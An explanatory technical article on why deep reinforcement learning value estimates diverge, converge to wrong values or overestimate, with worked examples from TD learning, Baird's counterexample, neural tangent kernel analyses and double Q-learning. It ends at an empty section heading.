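# Can deep reinforcement learning be made reliably stable, and what does that mean for safety-relevant uses?

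## How agents learn values, and four meanings of "stable"

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards, without being given the right answers. The program tries actions, records what follows and shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for this. Researchers have trained such programs to play backgammon, Go and video games at expert level, and companies have used them for pricing, dispatch and recommendations. But training is notoriously erratic. Most methods rely on a learned prediction of future reward, and that prediction can grow without limit, settle on the wrong numbers, or turn out well in one training run and badly in another with the same setup.

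### States, actions, rewards and values

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses an example small enough to check by hand. A manager looks after a bus engine that is in one of two *states*, low mileage or high mileage. Each period, the manager picks one of two *actions*, keeping the engine or replacing it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns a *reward* of 1, and half the time the engine then moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and the engine stays at high mileage. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 in either state and brings back a low-mileage engine. The *agent* is whatever makes the choices, here an algorithm in the manager's place, and the *environment* is everything outside it.

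Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A *discount factor*, written γ and set here to 0.9, multiplies a reward once for every period of delay, so the agent tries to maximise

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

This sum is called the *return*, and discounting keeps it finite. If rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so any learned prediction of the return above 10 must be wrong.

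A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. If the manager never replaces the engine, a high-mileage engine gives a reward of 0.2 at every step, so its value is 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The value of a low-mileage engine is about 3.45. The best policy is to keep a low-mileage engine and replace a high-mileage one. Under that policy, the value is 4.31 at high mileage and 5.34 at low mileage.

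It is often more useful to value a state and an action together, written Q(s, a). For the engine, if the manager acts in the best way afterwards, the values are:

| | Keep | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| Low mileage | 5.34 | 4.31 |
| High mileage | 4.08 | 4.31 |

The manager would never pay for a replacement based on immediate reward alone, but at high mileage the long-run value of replacing is 0.23 higher than that of not replacing.

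### Learning values from experience

Anyone who knows the probabilities and rewards can compute that table by solving a few equations. A reinforcement learning agent usually has only a record of what happened: in state s it took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, turns each such transition into a small correction:

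V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the current estimate, α is a step size, and the bracket is the *TD error*, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. Suppose the estimates are 5 for low mileage and 4 for high, and α is 0.1. The manager keeps a low-mileage engine, earns 1, and the mileage turns high. The TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −0.4, so the estimate for low mileage drops to 4.96. If the engine had stayed at low mileage, the error would have been +0.5 and the estimate would have risen to 5.05. The two outcomes are equally likely, so on average the estimate rises slowly towards the true value of 5.34.

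State values alone do not settle which action to take, because the agent would also need to know where each action leads. Q-learning, from Christopher Watkins's 1989 thesis, gets round this by learning Q directly:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. To act, the agent chooses the action with the largest entry in the row for its current state. When the table has a separate entry for every state-action pair, Q-learning converges to the true optimal values under standard conditions. The main ones are that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

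### Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning

The engine needs only four table entries, but backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and no program will ever visit more than a tiny fraction of them. *Function approximation* replaces the table with a formula whose parameters all the states share. The simplest kind is linear. It describes each state and action by a list of features x(s, a), such as mileage and age, and predicts Q(s, a) as a weighted sum of them. Q-learning then corrects the weights using w ← w + α δ x(s, a), where δ is the TD error. A neural network can also predict Q(s, a), but it has far more parameters and learns its own features. Sharing parameters allows generalisation, so experience with an engine at 90,000 miles also improves the prediction for one at 95,000. But it also means that correcting one prediction changes others, whether or not they needed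 correcting.

Both update rules also *bootstrap*, meaning that the target for one estimate contains another estimate. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, waits until an episode ends and uses the rewards actually received. That target is right on average, but it accumulates the randomness of every step and can't be used in a task that never ends. A bootstrapped target includes the randomness of only one step. On a small random-walk problem, Sutton found that TD learning converged faster than Monte Carlo and needed less data. But bootstrapping also passes any error in V(s′) into V(s).

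*Off-policy* learning means learning about one policy from data that a different policy produced. Q-learning is off-policy because the maximum in its target assumes the best next action, whatever the agent does next. It could therefore learn the best policy for replacing engines using data from a manager who decided by coin toss. An on-policy method learns the value of the behaviour it follows, including any random moves. Rawat describes a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff while sometimes moving at random. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, and the agent occasionally falls off during training. SARSA, an on-policy method, learns a path further from the edge.

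Off-policy learning lets an agent reuse data. With a *replay buffer*, the agent stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a large memory and trains on random draws from it, so one experience can be used in many updates and neighbouring updates do not all come from the same few moments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) gave their agents a buffer of a million transitions. They point out that the draws come from a mixture of past policies, which makes learning even more off-policy.

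Taking a maximum over actions is easy when there are two of them. It is hard when the action is the torque on a robot's joint, which can take any value in a range. *Actor-critic* methods avoid the problem by keeping two learned parts. The critic is a value function, which learns by TD updates. The actor is the policy itself, with parameters θ, and its update uses the critic's TD error:

θ ← θ + α δ ∇ log π(a | s)

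Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move θ to raise that probability. If the action turned out better than the critic predicted, δ is positive and the action becomes more likely; if it turned out worse, the action becomes less likely. Errors in the critic's values therefore cause wrong updates to the actor. Two common actor-critic algorithms are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gathers fresh data with its current policy before each round of updates, and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer.

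In their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn against combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Sutton named the *deadly triad* in 2015. Value estimates can grow without limit when all three are used, but instability is avoidable with any two. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, correcting one value can inadvertently change the value it bootstraps from, and an agent learning off-policy may not update that second value often enough to correct it.

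TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro described in 1994, combined bootstrapping with a neural network and came close to the level of a former world champion, but it learned on-policy, from games played by its own current policy. A year later Leemon Baird published a tiny problem that combined all three ingredients, and the weights grew without bound. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that games researchers widely thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful until 2013, when one learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. By 2015 that program, the deep Q-network (DQN), exceeded human-level play on 29 of 49 games. It learned despite containing the whole triad, in the form of a neural network, one-step Q-learning and a replay buffer.

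### Four meanings of "stable"

"Stable" can mean that DQN's parameters stay bounded, that they converge, that the point they converge to is accurate, or that training consistently produces a good policy. A method can meet one of these criteria and fail the next, so whether DQN counts as stable depends on which one is meant.

Linear Q-learning illustrates the difference between staying bounded and converging. Researchers long believed that its weights could grow without limit. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) builds on a 2024 result by Sean Meyn and proves that they do not, provided the agent favours actions with higher estimates, sometimes picks at random, and does not favour the higher-rated actions ever more strongly as the weights grow. The paper's bound on the average squared size of the weights combines a term that depends on the starting weights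 and shrinks to zero over time with a constant that does not shrink. The weights end up inside a bounded region but may keep moving within it. For Q-learning with a table, the paper instead bounds the distance to the optimal values, and that whole bound goes to zero. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that assuming the convergence of tables transfers to neural networks is a practical pitfall.

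Convergence also does not guarantee accuracy. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable variant of linear Q-learning that computes its targets from a delayed copy of the weights and truncates the estimates. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the distance from its goal beyond a function approximation error. That error reflects what the chosen features cannot represent, so more data does not remove it. If the features for the bus engine left out mileage, the two states, worth 5.34 and 4.31, would have to share one estimate, and no amount of training could make it right for both.

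How much accuracy an agent needs depends on where the errors fall. Adding 100 to every entry in the engine's table leaves the best action in each row unchanged, but subtracting 0.25 from the entry for replacing a high-mileage engine means the manager never replaces one again. In Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that some Q-learning runs played reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, even though no true value could exceed 100, which suggests that the ranking of the actions was still roughly right. More often, unrealistic values went with poor play. A correct ranking is also not enough when a system compares a value with a fixed limit, such as when a controller has to keep a critic's prediction of safety violations below a threshold.

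The evidence on repeatable training is less reassuring. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained 100 agents on each of 59 simulated control tasks, with identical settings but different random seeds. When the task was to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed, scoring around zero. The usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, did not cover the cluster of failures. PPO learns from data it has just collected, so the full triad is unlikely to explain these failures.

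Tanaka and Mahmood measured the spread between runs as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a share of the range of possible scores. They averaged it over 21 tasks on which none of four algorithms consistently did badly. In the last 100,000 steps of training, the spread was 33% for PPO and 25% for SAC. It was 11% for TD-MPC and 17% for TD-MPC2, which also plan ahead with a learned model of the environment. In their comparison runs with ordinary supervised learning, such as image classification, the spread never exceeded 5%. A narrow spread doesn't by itself show that an algorithm works well, because the spread is also narrow when every run fails. On 17 of 48 tasks, even the 95th-percentile run of TD-MPC scored below 200 out of 1,000.

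Safety depends mostly on accuracy and repeatability. Exploding values are easy to notice, but wrong values of plausible size are not. Once training ends, developers often freeze the policy and deploy it. What matters then is whether the values that shaped the policy were right about the actions it will take, and whether this training run was one of the successful ones, not whether the weights would have stayed bounded with more training. Developers who train in a simulator can discard bad runs if their tests expose them, but they can't do this when a system learns in live operation. Rawat cites a hotel revenue system that updated its Q-values from the returns it earned while running, so any failed learning would have cost the hotel money.

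Many studies do not report checking for bad runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that 38 did not mention multiple training runs or their variance. Only 22 reported several runs and analysed how much they differed.

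## How a value update runs away

Estimated values can grow without limit even in a problem with two states, one weight and no randomness. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate this with an example they credit to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997). The two states have features 1 and 2, so the weight w gives them estimated values of w and 2w. Every reward is zero, so the true values are also zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly.

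Suppose the first state always leads to the second, and the agent only ever updates the first. The TD error is 0 + γ × 2w − w, and the feature is 1, so the update is

w ← w + α (2γ − 1) w

If γ is above ½, each update moves any nonzero weight further from zero. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the weight grows by 8% per update, so a weight that starts at 1 reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates.

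Each update moves the first state's prediction toward its target, but it moves the target even further because the two states share a weight. When w is 1, the prediction is 1 and the target is 1.8, so the agent raises the prediction. Raising w to 1.08 also raises the target to 1.944, and the gap widens from 0.8 to 0.864. TD learning ignores this effect because it uses a *semi-gradient* update, which adjusts the prediction as if the target were constant. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

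Updating the second state pulls the weight back. Suppose that state leads only to itself. Its TD error is 2γw − 2w, and multiplying by the feature 2 gives a change proportional to −4(1 − γ)w. If the agent updates both states equally often, the two effects add up to

(2γ − 1) w − 4 (1 − γ) w = (6γ − 5) w

so the weight diverges when γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.9, an update to the first state adds 8% and an update to the second removes 4%. The agent therefore has to update the second state more than twice as often as the first. At γ = 0.99, it needs about 25 updates to the second state for each one to the first. An agent that learns from its own experience easily manages this, since it passes through the first state once and then stays in the second. An agent that learns from someone else's records may not.

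The result also depends on the formula for the values. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learned parameter u, making each value w × (feature + u), and started from the same estimates with equal updating. The values first grew as before, but then fell and converged to zero.

### Why on-policy data keeps linear learning stable

The same calculation works for any number of states and features. Let Φ be a table with one row of features per state, D a diagonal matrix holding each state's share of the updates, and P the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy the agent is evaluating. On average, linear TD learning changes the weights by

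w ← w + α (b − M w), where M = Φᵀ D (I − γP) Φ

and b depends on the rewards but not on w. The update stops changing the weights on average where Mw = b, which is the *fixed point*. Each step multiplies the distance to that point by I − αM. When there is only one weight, M is a number, and the distance shrinks for small steps if M is positive and grows if M is negative. In the two-state example with equal updating, M is (5 − 6γ)/2. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the first state 99% of the updates and sets γ to 0.99. M is then about −0.97, and the weight grows exponentially.

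With several weights, it is enough for M to be *positive definite*, meaning that xᵀMx is positive for every set of weights x other than zero. On-policy data guarantees this. Write v for the values that the weights x produce, so v = Φx. Then

xᵀMx = vᵀDv − γ vᵀDPv

The first term is the average of v(s)² over the states in the data. The second is γ times the average of v(s) multiplied by the expected value of the next state. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that average to the typical size of v(s) times the typical size of the expected next value, where "typical size" means the root of the mean square. Averaging over possible next states can't increase the mean square, so the second term is at most

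γ × √(average of v(s)²) × √(average of v(s′)²)

In the long run, an agent following the policy it evaluates enters each state as often as it leaves it. The next states in its data therefore have the same distribution as the current states, so the average of v(s)² is the same over both. This makes xᵀMx at least (1 − γ) times that average, which is positive as long as no feature is a combination of the others.

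Off-policy data breaks the equality. In the two-state example, when both states are updated equally often and w = 1, the average squared value is 2.5 over the current states but 4 over the next states. The data provides too few updates to the states whose values serve as targets.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that on-policy TD learning with a linear value function converges with probability one. They also showed that the error at the fixed point is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow. At γ = 0.9 that factor is 10, so the guarantee is weak unless the features fit well. Learning can diverge, they showed, if states are updated at frequencies unrelated to how the process moves between them.

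### Baird's counterexample

It is tempting to blame the two-state example on having too few weights. But Baird's problem diverges with eight weights for seven states, enough to represent any set of values exactly. One action, usually drawn as a solid arrow, leads to the seventh state from anywhere. The other, drawn as a dashed arrow, leads to one of the first six states at random. In the set-up of *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021), the policy that gathers data takes the dashed action with probability 6/7 and the solid one with probability 1/7, so it visits all seven states equally often. The agent is trying to evaluate a policy that always takes the solid action and would spend all its time in the seventh state. Every reward is zero, and the values are

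V(i) = 2wᵢ + w₈ for the first six states, and V(7) = w₇ + 2w₈

The usual starting weights are all 1 except for w₇, which is 10. The first six states then have a value of 3 and the seventh has a value of 12. With γ = 0.99, the target for each of the first six is 11.88, so six large corrections push the shared weight w₈ upwards. The seventh state's correction is tiny because its target is also 11.88, but its value counts w₈ twice, so it rises with w₈. One update per state, calculated from the starting weights, raises the first six values by about 89α each and their targets by about 105α, so the gap widens as in the two-state example.

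*High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (2023) reports 100 trials from these starting weights. With a step size of 0.02, the error of off-policy TD learning grew without limit. On the same problem, TDC, which corrects for each update's effect on the target, brought the error below 0.01 after 100,000 iterations.

### Converging to the wrong values

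Making the updates converge would not be enough. Kolter's *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* describes a two-state process in which the fixed point itself can be wrong by any amount. Each state is followed by either state with equal probability. The true values are 1 and 1.05, γ is 0.99, and the features are 1 and 1.051, so a weight near 1 gives almost perfect values.

Let p be the share of updates that go to the first state. On-policy data has p = 0.5, and the fixed point is a weight of 0.998. Kolter's formula for the fixed point gives quite different answers as p rises:

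| Share of updates to the first state | Weight at the fixed point |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.998 |
| 0.70 | 1.31 |
| 0.71 | 3.7 |

The fixed point is b/M, so it goes to infinity where M passes through zero, at a share slightly above 0.711. At p = 0.71, M is still positive, so ordinary TD learning converges, though very slowly, to values 3.7 times too high. Collecting more data with the same p would not correct the values, nor would solving for the fixed point directly.

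A run whose weight settles at 1.31 looks successful. Kolter identifies a set of off-policy distributions for which the error stays bounded. The bound replaces the on-policy factor 1/(1 − γ) with (1 + γκ)/(1 − γ), where κ equals 1 for on-policy data and rises as the data becomes more off-policy. Kolter's process shows that no such bound can hold for off-policy data in general.

### Divergence with on-policy data

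The on-policy guarantee depends on the values being linear in the weights. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear formula for the values that makes TD learning diverge on-policy. Their example has three states in a ring, and at each step the process either stays put or moves to the next state, with probability ½ each. All rewards are zero. A single parameter θ determines the three estimated values, and as θ increases, the point with those values as its coordinates spirals slowly outwards from zero.

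Because the three estimates on this spiral always sum to zero, averaging over the possible next states halves their size and rotates the point they define by 60 degrees. The TD target is therefore closer to zero than the current estimates, but also further round the spiral's centre. TD learning can only move the estimates along the spiral, so it can't move them straight towards the target. The direction along the spiral that best matches the TD error is forwards, which also leads outwards. As a result, θ keeps increasing and the estimates grow without limit, although the true values lie at the centre.

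Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called this formula "somewhat contrived" and said it was unclear whether neural networks could diverge in the same way. They meant the example as a warning rather than a reason to avoid all nonlinear formulas.

### How one update to a network changes other predictions

The linear analysis tracks the weights. For a neural network it is easier to track the predictions. Write x for a state-action pair and ∇Q(x) for the gradient of its predicted value, which lists how much the prediction would change if each parameter rose slightly. The *neural tangent kernel* measures the similarity of two pairs by multiplying their gradients together:

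k(x, x′) = ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(x′)

When the agent takes a small step to correct its prediction at x, that prediction changes in proportion to k(x, x), and the prediction at x′ changes in proportion to k(x′, x). In a table, the kernel is zero for any two different entries, so corrections never spread. For a linear formula, the kernel is the dot product of the two states' features. In the two-state example, it is 1 × 1 = 1 for the first state with itself and 1 × 2 = 2 for the first state with the second, so correcting the first state's value moves the second state's value twice as far.

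Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, used this to write one step of deep Q-learning as a change in the whole list of Q-values. Leaving out terms that are negligible for small steps, it is

Q ← Q + α K D (T − Q)

Here K is the table of kernel values, D again holds the share of updates each pair receives, and T is the list of bootstrapped targets. They correspond to the three parts of the deadly triad, with K coming from function approximation, D from the off-policy data, and T from bootstrapping. Because they are multiplied together, a kernel that is stable with one data distribution can be unstable with another.

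Achiam and colleagues then looked for conditions under which every step brings the values closer to the optimum. They proved that this happens for a fixed kernel if the step size is small enough and, for each pair i,

(1 + γ) × (sum over other pairs j of |K(i, j)| D(j)) ≤ (1 − γ) × K(i, i) D(i)

At γ = 0.99, the combined influence of all other pairs on a given pair has to stay below about 0.5% of that pair's influence on itself. Networks are useful because they generalise far more than that. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive and say it may not explain why even linear TD learning usually works. A network that fails the condition may still train well.

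Their analysis distinguishes several ways for training to fail. The step can be so large that the formula above no longer describes the update, or small enough for the formula to hold but still large enough to overshoot. The kernel can spread corrections too widely, or the data can leave out some state-action pairs, whose values then change only through generalisation from others. The last two problems can compound each other. Suppose the network slightly raises the values of pairs missing from the data. Bootstrapping then raises the targets of the pairs that lead to them, and correcting those pairs raises the missing pairs' values again.

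Achiam and colleagues built the PreQN algorithm to test whether generalisation was responsible. It multiplies the TD errors in each batch by the inverse of the batch's kernel matrix, so that correcting one pair's value has little effect on the others in the batch. On standard simulated robot tasks, PreQN was stable and scored close to or above the best methods of the time, without a delayed copy of the network or the other usual stabilisers. But it requires a lot of computation and only cancels interference within a batch.

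### Self-excitation

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, followed the errors themselves. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. Let X be the state-action pairs in the dataset, and let X* be the next states, each paired with the action the network currently rates highest there. Let u be the list of predictions minus targets, which is the list of TD errors with the signs reversed:

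u = Q(X) − [r + γ Q(X*)]

Write G(X, X) for the kernel values among pairs in the dataset and G(X*, X) for those between the next pairs and the dataset. A small gradient step with learning rate η then changes the predictions at X by −η G(X, X) u, and it changes those at X* by −η G(X*, X) u. Subtracting γ times the second change from the first gives the new errors:

u ← (I + ηA) u, where A = γ G(X*, X) − G(X, X)

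With a single transition from x to x*, A is the number γk(x*, x) − k(x, x). For the two-state example, this is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and a learning rate of 0.1 gives the 8% growth again.

If A is positive, each correction raises the target by more than it raises the prediction. The error grows, so the next correction is larger, and the cycle repeats. Yue and colleagues call this *self-excitation*. With many transitions, A is a matrix, and each of its eigenvalues gives the rate at which one pattern of errors grows or shrinks. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the errors grow without limit, and the pattern whose eigenvalue has the largest real part eventually dominates.

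Ordinary networks are prone to this because of how they extrapolate. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, behaves like a linear function far from its training data, so its kernel increases with distance. In a two-layer network that Yue and colleagues examined, a change to the prediction at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Large predictions at extreme points make extreme actions look best, so the greedy action tends to be at the edge of the permitted range. The targets then depend on the predictions that each update inflates most. Normalising the activity inside the network keeps the kernel from growing this way.

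Gaps in the data worsen the problem, for the same reason as in the two-state example. When a dataset contains whole trajectories, the next state in one transition is the current state in another, so training corrects its value too. Yue and colleagues broke this link by keeping only a random 1% of the transitions in standard datasets. The values then diverged in every offline algorithm they tested, including those designed to keep the policy near the data or the values low.

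### Predicting the crash

Yue and colleagues tested the eigenvalue rule on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets for simulated control tasks, using a three-layer network and a range of discount factors. The largest eigenvalue was positive in the runs whose values later passed one million, and a higher discount factor made this more likely. Within a run, the values stayed steady until the eigenvalue rose to a large positive number. Yue and colleagues present the eigenvalue as an early warning, but also report that it always surges at the same time as the values, which may leave little time to act.

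The theory also predicts how fast the values grow. In the linear examples, they grow exponentially. In a deeper network trained with plain gradient descent, they grow faster than that, because larger parameters also make the kernel larger. Multiplying all the parameters of an L-layer network by λ multiplies its output by about λ^L and its kernel by about λ^(2L−2). The growth rate therefore rises with the values, and they reach infinity after a finite number of steps. For two layers, the theory predicts that 1/‖u‖, the inverse of the size of the errors, falls linearly to zero.

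Yue and colleagues checked this on a toy task in which an agent moves around a plane in steps of 0.01, with eight possible actions and no rewards. The dataset has 100 state-action pairs. They fitted a line to 1/‖u‖ between steps 450 and 500 of training. The line reached zero at step 605, the same step at which the network's outputs stopped being valid numbers. This is strong evidence that they had found the mechanism, but they could only make the prediction once the explosion was well under way.

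Most practitioners train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so larger gradients do not produce larger steps. In a run that diverges, each parameter eventually changes by about the learning rate at every step. The overall size of the parameters therefore grows linearly, and the values grow roughly as t^L, where t is the number of training steps and L is the number of layers. The D4RL runs matched this: their three-layer networks produced values that grew with the cube of time, so doubling the number of steps multiplied the values by eight. At that rate, a run can finish with absurd values without crashing numerically.

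These results assume that the learning rate is very small, that the greedy actions have stopped changing, and that the kernel now changes only in overall scale. Yue and colleagues saw both the actions and the kernel settle in their experiments, but they say they do not fully understand why. They also left out the delayed copy of the network that most practical algorithms use for their targets, and they confined the analysis to offline data because new transitions in online learning keep changing the kernel.

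### An off-policy term and a nonlinear term

If the kernel is still changing, the curvature of the network matters too. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, separated its effect from that of the data. They asked how the average TD update changes when the parameters move slightly in some direction v. Learning is stable if the update always pushes back against such a movement, which requires the following sum to be negative for every v:

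γ E[(v · ∇Q(x′)) (v · ∇Q(x))] − E[(v · ∇Q(x))²] + E[δ vᵀ∇²Q(x) v]

E is the average over the data, δ is the TD error, and ∇²Q(x) is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the network curves.

The first two parts form the off-policy term. For linear values it equals −vᵀMv, and the earlier argument about M also applies to networks if gradients replace features. The term is guaranteed to be negative if the gradients at the next pairs are, on average, no larger than those at the current pairs. On-policy sampling ensures this, but with off-policy sampling the gradients at the next pairs can be arbitrarily large.

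The last part, the nonlinear term, multiplies the curvature by the TD error, so it can be large while predictions disagree with their targets and fades as they come to agree. It is zero for linear values, which have no curvature, so it plays no role in Baird's counterexample. In the spiral example, on-policy data keeps the off-policy term negative, so the nonlinear term must make the estimates diverge. Switching to on-policy data therefore removes only one of the two possible causes of instability in a neural network.

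Gallici and colleagues proved that TD learning converges if the sum is negative for all parameter values, the parameters stay within a bounded region and the step sizes shrink suitably. The data must also come from a fixed distribution or a fixed process, but an agent that learns online keeps changing its policy and therefore its data. Training can avoid diverging even if the condition on the sum fails, because a run may never visit the parameters where the sum is positive. Kolter's example shows that the learned values can be inaccurate even when the condition holds.

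### Very wide networks

Some theorems guarantee convergence for extremely wide neural networks. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) describe Xu and Gu's 2020 proof that deep Q-learning finds the optimal policy at a rate of 1/√T over T steps if the network is wide enough. Such a network has so many parameters that each one barely has to move from its random starting value to change the predictions by the required amount, so the gradients and the kernel hardly change during training. St-Arnaud and colleagues study the limit of infinite width, where the kernel is exactly constant and a formula gives the predictions at any moment in training.

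A constant kernel removes the nonlinear term, since the relevant second derivatives shrink towards zero as the width grows, but it leaves the off-policy term. A network with a constant kernel behaves like a linear formula whose features are its initial gradients, and the two-state example is also a linear formula. A convergence proof therefore needs a further assumption about the data or the targets. St-Arnaud and colleagues hold the targets fixed during each phase of training, which turns the phase into ordinary regression, and they assume that each action has only one possible outcome. They also scale all inputs to the same length. For their kernel, this means that no pair is more similar to another pair than to itself, which rules out self-excitation from a single transition. They also describe a result by Che and colleagues (2024), which shows that overparameterised linear networks with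 periodically refreshed targets converge on the training dataset but gives no bound on the error of the resulting values.

If a network stays so close to its starting point that its gradients never change, it does not learn new features, and learning features is a main reason for using a deep network. The theorems also do not apply to the runs in which Yue and colleagues measured divergence, because the parameters in those runs moved further and further from their starting values.

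## Overestimation, and how often deep Q-learning goes wrong

Q-learning can also learn values that are far too high without any runaway feedback, even when it stores them in a table. This happens because its target uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, and the highest estimate is usually one with a positive error.

Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and each value estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. It is positive unless all ten errors are negative, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. With two actions the highest estimate would average 0.56, and with a hundred it would average 2.51.

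Estimation errors can cause overestimation even if they are not random or independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if a state's m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error. For ten actions and C = 1, the overestimate is at least 1/3. They also fitted polynomials to exact values, using different sample points for each action. The maximum of the fitted curves was still too high almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched the sample points better but produced larger overestimates between them.

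### How the bias compounds

Bootstrapping passes the bias back from state to state. Suppose all rewards are zero, γ is 0.99, and every state has ten actions like those above. The first backup gives a target of 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52 instead of 0. If fresh errors of the same size then enter, the next maximum averages 1.52 + 1.54, and the next target is 3.03. After 100 backups the bias is about 97, and it levels off at the value B for which

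B = γ (B + 1.54), so B = 1.54 γ / (1 − γ) ≈ 152

At γ = 0.9 it would level off at about 14. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) gives the same factor, 1/(1 − γ), for how bootstrapping errors accumulate in general.

The figure of 152 is close to a worst case. Averaging over many transitions shrinks the errors, and a network's errors for different actions often have the same sign, so taking the maximum adds less overestimation. Unlike the growth caused by self-excitation, this growth also stops, as long as the errors do not grow with the values.

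Tabular Q-learning with shrinking step sizes eventually averages the errors away, but this can take a very long time. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) tests Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option to walk away. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. After 100,000 updates of every action with γ = 0.95, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Step sizes that shrank more slowly reduced this to about $9.60, which would still keep the agent gambling. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the bias in a similarly simple problem, and that bound rises with the number of actions and the variance of the rewards.

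Small TD errors can add up to large value errors. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that a learned value equals the expected discounted sum of future rewards minus the expected discounted sum of future TD errors. If every estimate is 0.1 above its target and γ = 0.99, the learned values are 10 too high.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, observed this kind of accumulation in a task with up to 4,096 states in a line. One action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary DQN with a version that bootstraps only after 64 steps. The two had similar TD errors, but ordinary DQN's value estimates were much less accurate, and the errors in its value estimates grew with distance from the goal. Making the network larger or lowering the learning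 rate helped little or not at all. The training data covered all states evenly, so gaps in the data cannot explain the result.

### Double Q-learning

Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best next action and to value it, so an error that gets an action chosen also inflates its value. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning separates the two jobs. It keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and picks one at random to update at each step. When it picks Q₁, the update is

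Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α [r + γ Q₂(s′, a\*) − Q₁(s, a)]

where a\* is the action that Q₁ rates highest in s′. The tables learn from separate experiences. If their errors are independent, Q₂'s error for the chosen action is zero on average, and the bias in the ten-action example disappears.

When the actions are not equally good, double Q-learning can underestimate. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, again with unit normal errors, the correct maximum is 1. Q₁ picks the worse action about 24% of the time, so the value from Q₂ averages 0.76, while the ordinary maximum averages 1.20.

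DQN already keeps a delayed copy of its network to compute targets. Double DQN, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver introduced in 2015, lets the current network choose the next action and uses the delayed copy to estimate that action's value. They found that DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the overestimates became extreme, and DQN's scores fell as its value estimates rose. Double DQN was much more stable, although only the target differed. It raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. But overestimation does not always hurt performance, since DQN played Pong optimally with value estimates that were slightly too high.

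Double DQN's delayed copy of the network is a poor substitute for an independent estimate because it shares most of the current network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained one network with two outputs, each a value function that provided targets for the other. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Fully separate networks reduced the bias further and often underestimated, but their overall advantage over Double DQN was 23%, compared with 31% for the single network. Giving each separate network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates again and substantially harmed performance.

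### The clipped double critic

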